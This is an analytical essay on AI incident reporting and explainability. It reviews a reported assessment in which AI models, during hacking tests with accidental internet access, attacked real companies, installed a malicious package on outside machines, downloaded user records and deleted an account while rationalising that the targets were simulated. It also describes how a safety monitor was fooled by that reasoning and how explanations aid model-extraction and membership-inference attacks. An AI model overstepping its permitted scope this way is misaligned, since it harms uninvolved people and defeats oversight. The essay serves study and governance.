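*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four incidents in tests that the same outside partner had built. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find hidden information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration. The prompts also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in released products.

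| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository, where 15 outside machines installed it, and reached a security company's live database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
| Internal research model | Tried to access several unrelated systems, got into one and downloaded files | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
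| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four separate runs, attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account | The model lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | Gained control of an outside party's system and read one person's personal information | The model used up its token budget |

Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The records contain the actions in order and the text the model wrote before each one. They also show that the early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task after making its target unreachable. The command for abandoning the task did not work because of another misconfiguration.

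Anthropic could establish all this without knowing why any model behaved as it did, but finding the right records was difficult. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. It later searched about 481 million. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. According to one of the Code's recitals, relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of an incident, so developers need to keep track of it beforehand.

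### The first explanation and its revision

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It described them as closer to operational failures and said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the targets were simulated.

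By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements. It now attributed the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on.

The investigators found the strongest evidence of bias in Mythos 5 by showing each of its tool results, without the surrounding transcript, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified the system as real after only about 1 per cent of its actions. It described 72 per cent as part of a simulation and ignored the question in the rest. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about its situation changed how it interpreted what it saw.

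The same comparison for the internal research model covered only the period when it was investigating whether the internet was real. Fresh copies of the model classified 66 per cent of the evidence as real, compared with 31 per cent in the original reasoning.

### Editing the record to find a cause

The investigators changed some of the text in the transcripts and restarted the models partway through to find out what had affected their decisions. The company's staff could use the same method to investigate the emailed contract.

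| Model | Change to the transcript | Reruns in which the model went ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing the package | None | About 45% |
| | Stronger hints that the system was real | About 45% |
| | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Internal research model, at the point where it had stopped | None | 94.5% |
| | A statement in its own reasoning that the system was real | 0% |
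| Opus 4.7, after finding the real company | None | 69% |
| | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| | A notice refusing access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| | An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

With the hints, the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, yet it went ahead just as often. This is good evidence against the July explanation. If the model had gone ahead because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it do so less often. But a plain statement did stop it from publishing the package by the original route, so whether the target was real had some effect on its behaviour. In 22 per cent of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

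Mythos 5 also tended to continue what it had already begun. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped it immediately in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40 per cent after three more turns of its own activity.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. Its reasoning correctly described the website it had found and the site's users as real, but treated the company as part of the exercise. Evidence that the company was real therefore made almost no difference, though evidence that the model lacked permission made a large one.

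All the incidents have the same immediate cause, and Anthropic believes that none would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A security team could close the case by fixing the connection. The results still matter for prevention because the same models may one day work somewhere with an intentional internet connection. There, a clear list of permitted systems would probably help Opus 4.7, but one instruction at the start of a long task might not be enough for Mythos 5. An approved way to abandon a broken task might also help. When the investigators let the research model abandon the task this way, it did so every time within four turns of losing its original target.

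The experiments have limits. A restarted model inherits a long history of its own harmful actions, which may make it more likely to continue. Other language models simulated some of the responses and judged most of the results. Anthropic trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them, and is less certain about the reruns and the interpretability results. This ranking is debatable, because the first two methods depend on the model reporting its reasons honestly, and relying on such reports led to the mistaken July explanation. The reruns measure what happens when something changes, which is closer to what a root cause analysis needs.

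### What interpretability added

The investigators also looked for differences between what the models wrote and their internal activity. They used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, and a tool that measures how strongly an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

For Mythos 5, they found:

- **Signs of doubt:** activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text used as a control.
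- **Signs that it was real:** in 44 of 234 actions (19 per cent) where the reasoning called the environment simulated, the description of the internal activity indicated that it was real.
- **Signs of rationalisation:** in 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions (4 per cent), the descriptions repeatedly contained phrases such as "building a justification for continuing".

Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That caution is justified because the autoencoders can invent details, and the 19 per cent figure would be more informative alongside a false-alarm rate from an environment that really was simulated. The third result could also be innocent, since a model writing an argument for continuing is building a justification whether or not it is being honest.

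Interpretability therefore supported an explanation that rested mainly on other methods. The investigators would have reached much the same main conclusions without it, and they could not have said with any confidence why Mythos 5 continued if they had relied on it alone.

They also looked for a cause in the models' training and found no single one. The best lead came from an experiment that gave a version of Mythos 5 more training on how to respond appropriately to obstacles and limits. That version averaged about 2.8 on a scale where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had removed some early versions of this training before release, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now thinks the removal was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

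Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate independently. An independent investigation is important because Anthropic chose the experiments, ran them on its own models and used Claude for part of the analysis.

### From a security record to a root cause

The Code requires a developer reporting an incident to describe the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events and its own response, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. If Anthropic had to report the Mythos 5 incident under the Code, its security staff could write nearly all of this from logs and conversations with the affected companies.

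Records would also provide part of the root cause analysis. The transcript contains the outputs and the inputs, which include the false statement that the model had no internet access. The failed safety measure was the misconfigured environment.

A report that stopped at the misconfiguration would explain how the model could reach outside systems, but not why it continued after finding strong evidence that they were real. The Code requires the report to cover the factors behind the outputs and gives inputs and failed safety measures only as examples, so biased reasoning seems to belong in the report too. Including it would require the developer to form and test a hypothesis about the model, in addition to collecting records.

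The Code's incident rules do not name a method for this. For Opus 4.7, the reruns would probably be the most useful evidence, because a regulator with access to the model could repeat them and check whether the notice refusing access still reduced attacks from about 69 to 23 per cent, without having to settle what the model believed.

The timetable is realistic for a large developer. act legal notes that the first seven items go into the initial report, so the root cause analysis can come later. The final report is due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident. Anthropic revised its July explanation in about six weeks. If it had been required to give a final explanation within the first 15 days, it might well have submitted the wrong one.

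The American laws do not create the same demand, because they do not require developers to give the cause of an incident. Their reporting forms must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers may amend a report if they learn more.

### A definition that depends on an explanation

Based on the published facts, the four incidents probably do not qualify as "critical safety incidents" under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Most of the definition concerns death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

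The remaining category covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A log can show that a monitor failed, but deciding whether the model deceived it may require an explanation.

After the incidents, Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through one of its own monitors, which looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the investigators removed that reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. It would look like deception if the model had written something it internally represented as false, but not if it had simply misjudged the evidence. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal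 evidence or evade oversight, but the interpretability results were too weak to rule out some insincerity in what the model wrote.

The same monitor caught the internal research model only because the model's written reasoning identified the harm, so removing the reasoning is not a general solution.

### Testing before release

Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Both American laws allow a system card to serve as the required transparency report. Large developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A card that contained only behavioural tests would meet this requirement.

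Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. None of them included both mixed signals about whether a system was real and a task with no permitted solution. The company has since added such a test to its standard set. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cites the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as showing that Fable 5.1 still sometimes reasons in a biased way, but significantly less often than older models.

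Interpretability could help with a weakness in such tests. In every run where a newer model caused severe harm, it had first correctly stated that the environment was simulated, so the result does not show what the model would do if it thought the environment was real. Developers can use interpretability tools to check whether a model's internal activity during a test matches what it writes about its surroundings. But after the Mythos 5 investigation, they should treat the answer as a reason to run more tests, not as proof of how the model will behave once released.

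American law gives the public even less information about models that a company never releases. SB 53 would not require a transparency report for Anthropic's internal research model. A large developer must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the summaries are exempt from public records law.

### The European Commission's response

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Two days earlier, Foo's Reuters article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* had reported that the Commission was in talks with the two companies. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

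In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews, says that the two companies had volunteered documents but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The Commission also wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

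Most of these questions call for records rather than an explanation of why the models acted as they did. A lawyer told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers is itself punishable, so a company can't safely ignore the questions.

No formal investigation had begun by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies but could start proceedings in December or January. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of yearly sales.

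The main legal obstacle is an exemption for research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026) reports that the exemption explicitly does not cover real-world testing, but that it is unclear how this applies when a model leaves a supposedly contained environment and affects real systems. A developer could argue that it never chose to test in the real world, and the Commission could answer that the affected companies suffered a real attack, whatever the developer intended.

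People familiar with the Commission's plans suggested another argument to Bloomberg, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument seems stronger for models that a company later releases. The Code requires a signatory to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, so tests that form part of that assessment are hard to separate from the released product. Anthropic later released Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, and it described the tests as ones it regularly runs before release. The argument is weaker for Anthropic's internal research model. If that model never goes on the market, the exemption may cover its tests completely, even though it broke into a real system too.

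## Where security monitoring and explanation differ, conflict and combine

A bank that uses a loan model has to monitor it for attacks, validate it and explain loan refusals. These tasks use much of the same data but differ in almost every other way.

| | Security monitoring | Model-risk validation | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question asked | Is someone attacking or misusing the system, or is it failing? | Is the model sound, and does it still perform? | Why did the system produce this output? |
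| Object examined | Events: inputs, outputs, actions and access | A model's design, data and results across many cases | The link between an input and an output, or the model's general logic |
| Audience | Security analysts and incident responders | Validators, managers and bank supervisors | Affected people, overseers, auditors and investigators |
| Timing | Continuous | Before use, then regularly | Usually after a decision; for an overseer, before it takes effect |
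| Artefact produced | Logs, alerts and incident reports | Validation reports and performance thresholds | A letter, a list of factors or a root cause analysis |
| Test of success | Staff catch attacks quickly, with few false alarms | Predictions match results | The reason is true of the system, and the reader can use it |
| Typical failure | A missed attack, or too many alerts to check | Good average results that hide a false pattern | A plausible reason that is wrong |

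The most important difference is how success is tested, because that determines whether an organisation finds out it has failed. Organisations often discover a missed intrusion eventually, and loan defaults show when a lending model was too optimistic. But a wrong reason in a refusal letter may never be noticed, because the applicant can't see the model and has nothing to compare the letter with, so the bank has to check for such errors deliberately.

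The evidence needed to explain an AI system's action may be gone by the time someone asks. Investigators who ask why an agent sent an email six weeks earlier need the documents, model version and settings the agent had at the time. If the security team kept only what its alert required, the investigators may be unable to test possible explanations.

The practices start to conflict because their audiences differ. Security staff try to limit what outsiders learn about a system, and every explanation gives an outsider some information about it.

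### What explanations reveal about a model

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs and uses the replies to train a copy. A competitor could use the copy for free, and a fraudster could practise on a copy of a bank's model without setting off the bank's alerts. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on extraction.

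Some explanations help attackers copy a model much more than others. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes as each input changes, so a single gradient reveals every weight of a linear model. In one experiment with images of handwritten digits, a copy reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 gradients, while reaching the same accuracy with ordinary answers took 1,000. Counterfactuals also help, because each one is a point near the boundary between approval and refusal. On a standard income dataset, 1,000 queries with counterfactuals produced a copy that agreed with the original about 93 per cent of the time.

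Lists of important factors seem to reveal less. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed an earlier attack, Autolycus, which uses SHAP or LIME to decide which inputs to vary next. Across six datasets and five kinds of model, following the rankings gave no systematic advantage over picking inputs at random.

The range limits in LIME's output were more useful to the attacker. By default, LIME sorts each numerical input into one of four ranges and reports the limits of that range, such as an income between £25,000 and £38,000. Using those limits as the next values to try improved the copy's agreement with the original model by up to 41 percentage points. But the limits are quartiles of the background data and don't depend on the model, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them without LIME.

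Magara and colleagues then built an attack that requests no explanations. It outperformed Autolycus by 16.3 points when the service withheld LIME's ranges and by 7.0 points when the service supplied them. Part of that lead comes from better ways of choosing queries. The attacker needs realistic data, access to the model's probabilities and knowledge of the model's type. When an attacker has all three, a service gains little security by hiding LIME's ranges.

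These results weaken the excuse that refusal letters must be vague to avoid helping attackers. A ranked list of reasons, which is roughly what Regulation B requires, probably adds little to what an attacker could learn from the scores. Counterfactuals, which suit the GDPR better, carry a higher risk. Magara and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for neural networks or other explanation methods.

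### What explanations reveal about people

An explanation can also expose the person it was written for. Anyone who knows a linear model's weights and the average inputs can work backwards from an applicant's Shapley shares:

xᵢ = average of xᵢ + φᵢ / wᵢ

In application 5517, debt had a share of −0.60, a weight of −0.04 and an average of 30 per cent of income. The applicant's debts were therefore 30 + 0.60/0.04 = 45 per cent of income. Oksuz and colleagues cite a proof that exact Shapley values allow this kind of reconstruction for linear regression, and experiments in which researchers approximated people's data from explanations of more complex models. Protecting the training data doesn't help people whose data isn't in it. In another study, explanations revealed race or sex better than predictions did, even when the model had never received that information, because other inputs were correlated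 with it.

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether someone's record was in the training data. For a loan model, success might reveal that the person once borrowed from the bank. For a model trained only on patients with one disease, it would reveal a diagnosis. *Explanations Leak* (2026) warns that counterfactuals make these attacks more effective because they reveal which features and boundary regions a model relies on.

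The measured risk varies widely. On a dataset of home-equity loans, one attack used the distance between each person and their counterfactual. It identified 5.13 per cent of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. With 1,000 people in each group, it would make about 51 correct flags and 10 false ones. But if only one in 100 of the people tested had been in the data, about 95 per cent of the flags would be wrong. In several tests on other datasets, the attack did little better than guessing.

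Some published figures also overstate how much explanations contribute to attacks, because researchers introduced a better attack and an explanation at the same time. Isolating the explanation's effect requires running the same attack with and without it. One study of image classifiers did this and found that much of the improvement remained without the explanations.

### Limiting detail by audience

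A bank can reduce these risks by giving each audience only the detail it needs. Validators might see exactly how much each input contributed to the result, while loan officers see the main factors and applicants receive their reasons in words. The law limits how much detail the bank can withhold from applicants, because it must still give them accurate and specific reasons.

Limiting the number of queries also helps. A bank that explains only real applications gives an attacker far less material than a website that explains any input a visitor enters. An alert for hundreds of near-identical applications would protect both the explanations and the cut-off. However, Oksuz and colleagues point out that attacks using counterfactuals may need so few queries that they resemble normal use, and that an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts.

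The evidence for other defences is mixed. *DeepLeak* (Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on image models, methods such as adding noise to explanations and masking parts of them reduced membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent, while making the explanations at most 3.3 per cent less useful on average. Against an extraction attack, a simple alteration of the explanations lowered the copied model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Access controls and storage limits directly address the theft of stored explanations, but the review lists them as proposals without experimental results.

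Differential privacy adds noise during training to guarantee mathematically that no single training record can affect the model much. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, cites experiments in which differential privacy made post hoc explanations much less faithful. The guarantee also does not protect the applicant whose refusal the bank is explaining. The bank could add noise to the explanation, but then two requests about the same refusal would produce different answers, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to state the actual reasons.

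### The privacy cost of detailed logs

Logs create a similar conflict. To find out why the company's agent emailed a contract to a stranger, investigators need the invoice, the user's earlier messages and the address book. A log that holds all of this for every task duplicates the company's confidential files and includes data about many people who have nothing to do with any incident. Deleting entries after a month would limit the damage from a theft, but would also destroy the evidence of any attack discovered later.

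Stored explanations make the problem worse because they can reveal deleted data. If a bank deleted incomes and debts from an old log but kept the Shapley shares, a thief who knew the model could use the formula above to recover the deleted figures. The bank should protect explanations as strictly as the data behind them and delete both at the same time. It could also keep sensitive content in a separate store with stricter access controls, and put only a reference number in the log that security analysts read every day.

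### How each practice helps the other

Explanations can expose faults in data that monitoring would miss. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that classifies skin images. It misclassified a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in a picture to which someone had added the word "regular". The researchers ranked the model's internal components by their contribution to the answer and found that the top one responded to text. When they suppressed it, the model recognised the melanoma. A log would have recorded only a valid image and a normal response. This is a single example, and the researchers already knew the answer was wrong, but the explanation gave them a specific fault to look for in other images.

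Explanations can also shorten the search for the cause of an alert. Suppose the bank's scores fall sharply. The security team finds no intruder, and the validators confirm that the scores have shifted. If the average Shapley share of income has changed and the other shares have not, staff can check the income data first. They might find that a supplier has begun sending monthly incomes instead of annual ones.

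Logs, in turn, make explanations reproducible. As Hwang and colleagues showed, running SHAP twice can produce different top reasons for the same refusal. To reconstruct the reasons it gave an applicant, a bank needs to have kept:

- the application data and the exact version of the model
- the method of explanation, its settings and its random seed
- the reference applicants used for comparison
- the letter it sent

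Without the reference applicants, an auditor could not tell an honest change of method from an attempt to hide a factor.

### Is it enough to watch outputs and corrections?

Tempest-Walters (2025), in *AI Epidemiology*, argues that institutions can govern AI without understanding its internals. They would record each output, whether an expert accepted or overrode it, what the expert did instead and what happened afterwards. A loan officer might then see a warning that experts had overridden 75 per cent of similar recommendations. A revised version of the paper makes narrower claims and presents the idea as research still to be done.

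The argument's starting premise is that existing methods cannot reliably explain large models. Tempest-Walters cites an experiment in which manipulated reference data cut the apparent importance of race in a SHAP audit by 90 per cent, although the model's decisions remained just as discriminatory. The best objection is that an institution rarely needs a complete explanation. An auditor could have prevented that manipulation by choosing the reference data, and probes are already useful in live products even though they explain very little.

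Another premise is that statistical evidence can justify action before anyone knows the mechanism. Doll and Hill linked smoking to lung cancer partly by following 34,439 British doctors, and the United States required warnings on cigarettes in 1965, long before researchers worked out the molecular details. But cigarettes changed slowly, while a supplier may replace a model within months. Tempest-Walters would rely on data pooled from all models until enough had accumulated about the new one, which works only if the new model fails in the same ways as the old one.

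The argument also assumes that failures are visible in the outputs. Many are, such as a recommendation that contradicts the bank's policy. The strongest objection is that some failures are rare or look like good answers. If a model fails once in 100,000 outputs, an institution must examine about 300,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure, and a single failure is not enough to establish a pattern. A model that behaves well until it meets a particular trigger would have an excellent record up to that point.

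Finally, expert corrections and later outcomes have to show which outputs were wrong. In experiments by Belton and colleagues and by Gaudeul and colleagues, people missed errors and brought in their own prejudices, which gives reason to doubt the corrections. Tempest-Walters recognises that experts can be biased and relies on real outcomes to correct for this. In lending, however, there is no repayment outcome for applicants who were refused.

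The scoring system has barely been tested. The revised paper applies it to 19 fictional rheumatology cases, each with treatment plans from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists. A Gemini model scored every plan twice. Its two scores matched in 84 per cent of cases for agreement with medical guidelines and in 81 per cent for support from evidence. The specialists' plans scored highest on guidelines but below GPT-4's on evidence, partly because the scorer gave no credit for evidence outside the guideline document. The test shows that the scores are fairly repeatable but does not show whether they predict harm.

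The opposing argument is that detecting rare or hidden failures requires knowledge of a model's internals. It assumes that some serious failures give no warning in ordinary use, which is hard to dispute, and that examining the internals would reveal them, for which current evidence is weak. Mahale's analysts would have given conflicting accounts of a very small model. A probe needs examples of what it should detect, so it too could miss an unprecedented failure.

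Institutions can also experiment on the system from outside, an option that neither argument covers. For example, a validator could find the boosted credit model's false pattern by changing the number of missed payments in real applications. Anthropic's reruns after the 2026 test incidents used the same approach on language models. For most banks, such experiments are currently a better choice than studying the model's internals, but they find only what someone thinks to test, so research on internals is still worthwhile.

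### Who does the work

The available evidence suggests that explanation work in organisations often stays with technical staff. Labarta and colleagues cite a 2020 study which found that explanations of individual outputs mostly helped developers with internal debugging. They also cite an industry report in which lack of transparency was the second most commonly reported AI risk, but not among the risks that organisations most often acted on. Neither finding shows how security, risk and data-science teams divide the work.

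The rules give validators and security staff clear roles. Responsibility for a refusal letter is easier to lose track of, because data scientists may choose the method, lawyers the wording and customer-service staff when to send it. If the letter gives the wrong main reason, each group could assume that another had checked it.

*Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022), written at the security company Rapid7, proposes extending security routines to cover this kind of harm. In a design review, reviewers would ask which actions follow automatically from a prediction, and whether staff could use the logs to find bad behaviour that someone had reported. A threat model would cover the harm a system could do to its users as well as the harm attackers could do to the system. The proposal is attractive because security teams already run such reviews, but they may treat a misleading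 explanation as less urgent than an intrusion because nobody has broken in.

### Storing explanations and tracking their quality

*X-SYS* is a software design that combines explanation with record-keeping. It stores explanations together with the versions of the model and data that produced them, logs what users do, and gives developers fuller access than end users. Labarta and colleagues have used it to build one system, for models that work with images. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the design helps the people who build such systems, or measured its performance under realistic load.

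Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, goes further and proposes measuring the quality of explanations continuously. Each week, staff take a sample of 500 decisions and give each explanation a score:

Q = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Coverage is how much of the prediction the eight most important inputs account for. Agreement is how closely SHAP's and LIME's rankings of the inputs match. Stability is how closely the explanation resembles the previous week's explanations for similar decisions. The "Explainability Debt Score" is the share of sampled decisions for which no available method reaches 0.75.

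Pathak reports a year of results from a fraud-detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day. Its accuracy stayed at about 98 per cent while the debt score rose from 0.11 to 0.23. If that is right, explanations can get worse while ordinary performance measures look normal, which is a good reason to monitor explanations separately.

The published figures do not support the paper's main claim, that the method predicted a breach of its limit six months ahead. The final score was 0.23, below the limit of 0.25. The score rose by 0.12 over 51 weeks, or about 0.0024 a week, but the paper reports a rate of 0.008. The paper forecast a breach in week 50, but starting from 0.17 in week 26, the score would reach the limit in week 36 at the reported rate and in about week 60 at the actual rate.

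Another headline result is that 78 per cent of the debt came from transactions above $10,000, which made up 12 per cent of all transactions. The paper gives this group a debt score of 0.62. In a representative sample, the group would contribute 0.12 × 0.62, or about 0.07, which is about a third of the overall score of 0.23 rather than 78 per cent. The sample deliberately over-represented large transactions, but allowing for that raises the contribution to about 0.29, which is more than the overall score.

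The quality formula also fails to test whether an explanation is true. An explanation with a coverage of 0.80, an agreement of 0.40 and a stability of 0.90 scores 0.40 + 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.70 and fails. With an agreement of 0.60, it would score 0.76 and pass. The SHAP explanation could be identical in both cases, and the scores could differ only because of LIME's random variation. Two methods can agree and both be wrong. The framework includes monthly reviews in which experts judge the explanations, but the paper gives no results from them.

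Pathak has applied for a patent on parts of the framework and presents it as a way to comply with Article 13 of the AI Act, giving August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Digital Omnibus postponed that article, and the Act's credit-scoring entry exempts fraud detection in any case.

The weekly sample is still worth adopting, with a better test. For each sampled refusal, a bank could change the input that the letter gives as the main reason, such as the applicant's debts, then rerun the model and record whether the score moved as the letter implied. With 500 refusals and an error rate near 10 per cent, the margin of error would be under three percentage points, small enough for the bank to notice if the rate doubled. The bank could also ask a few applicants each month what they thought their letters meant, since calculations on the model can't test how applicants understand them.
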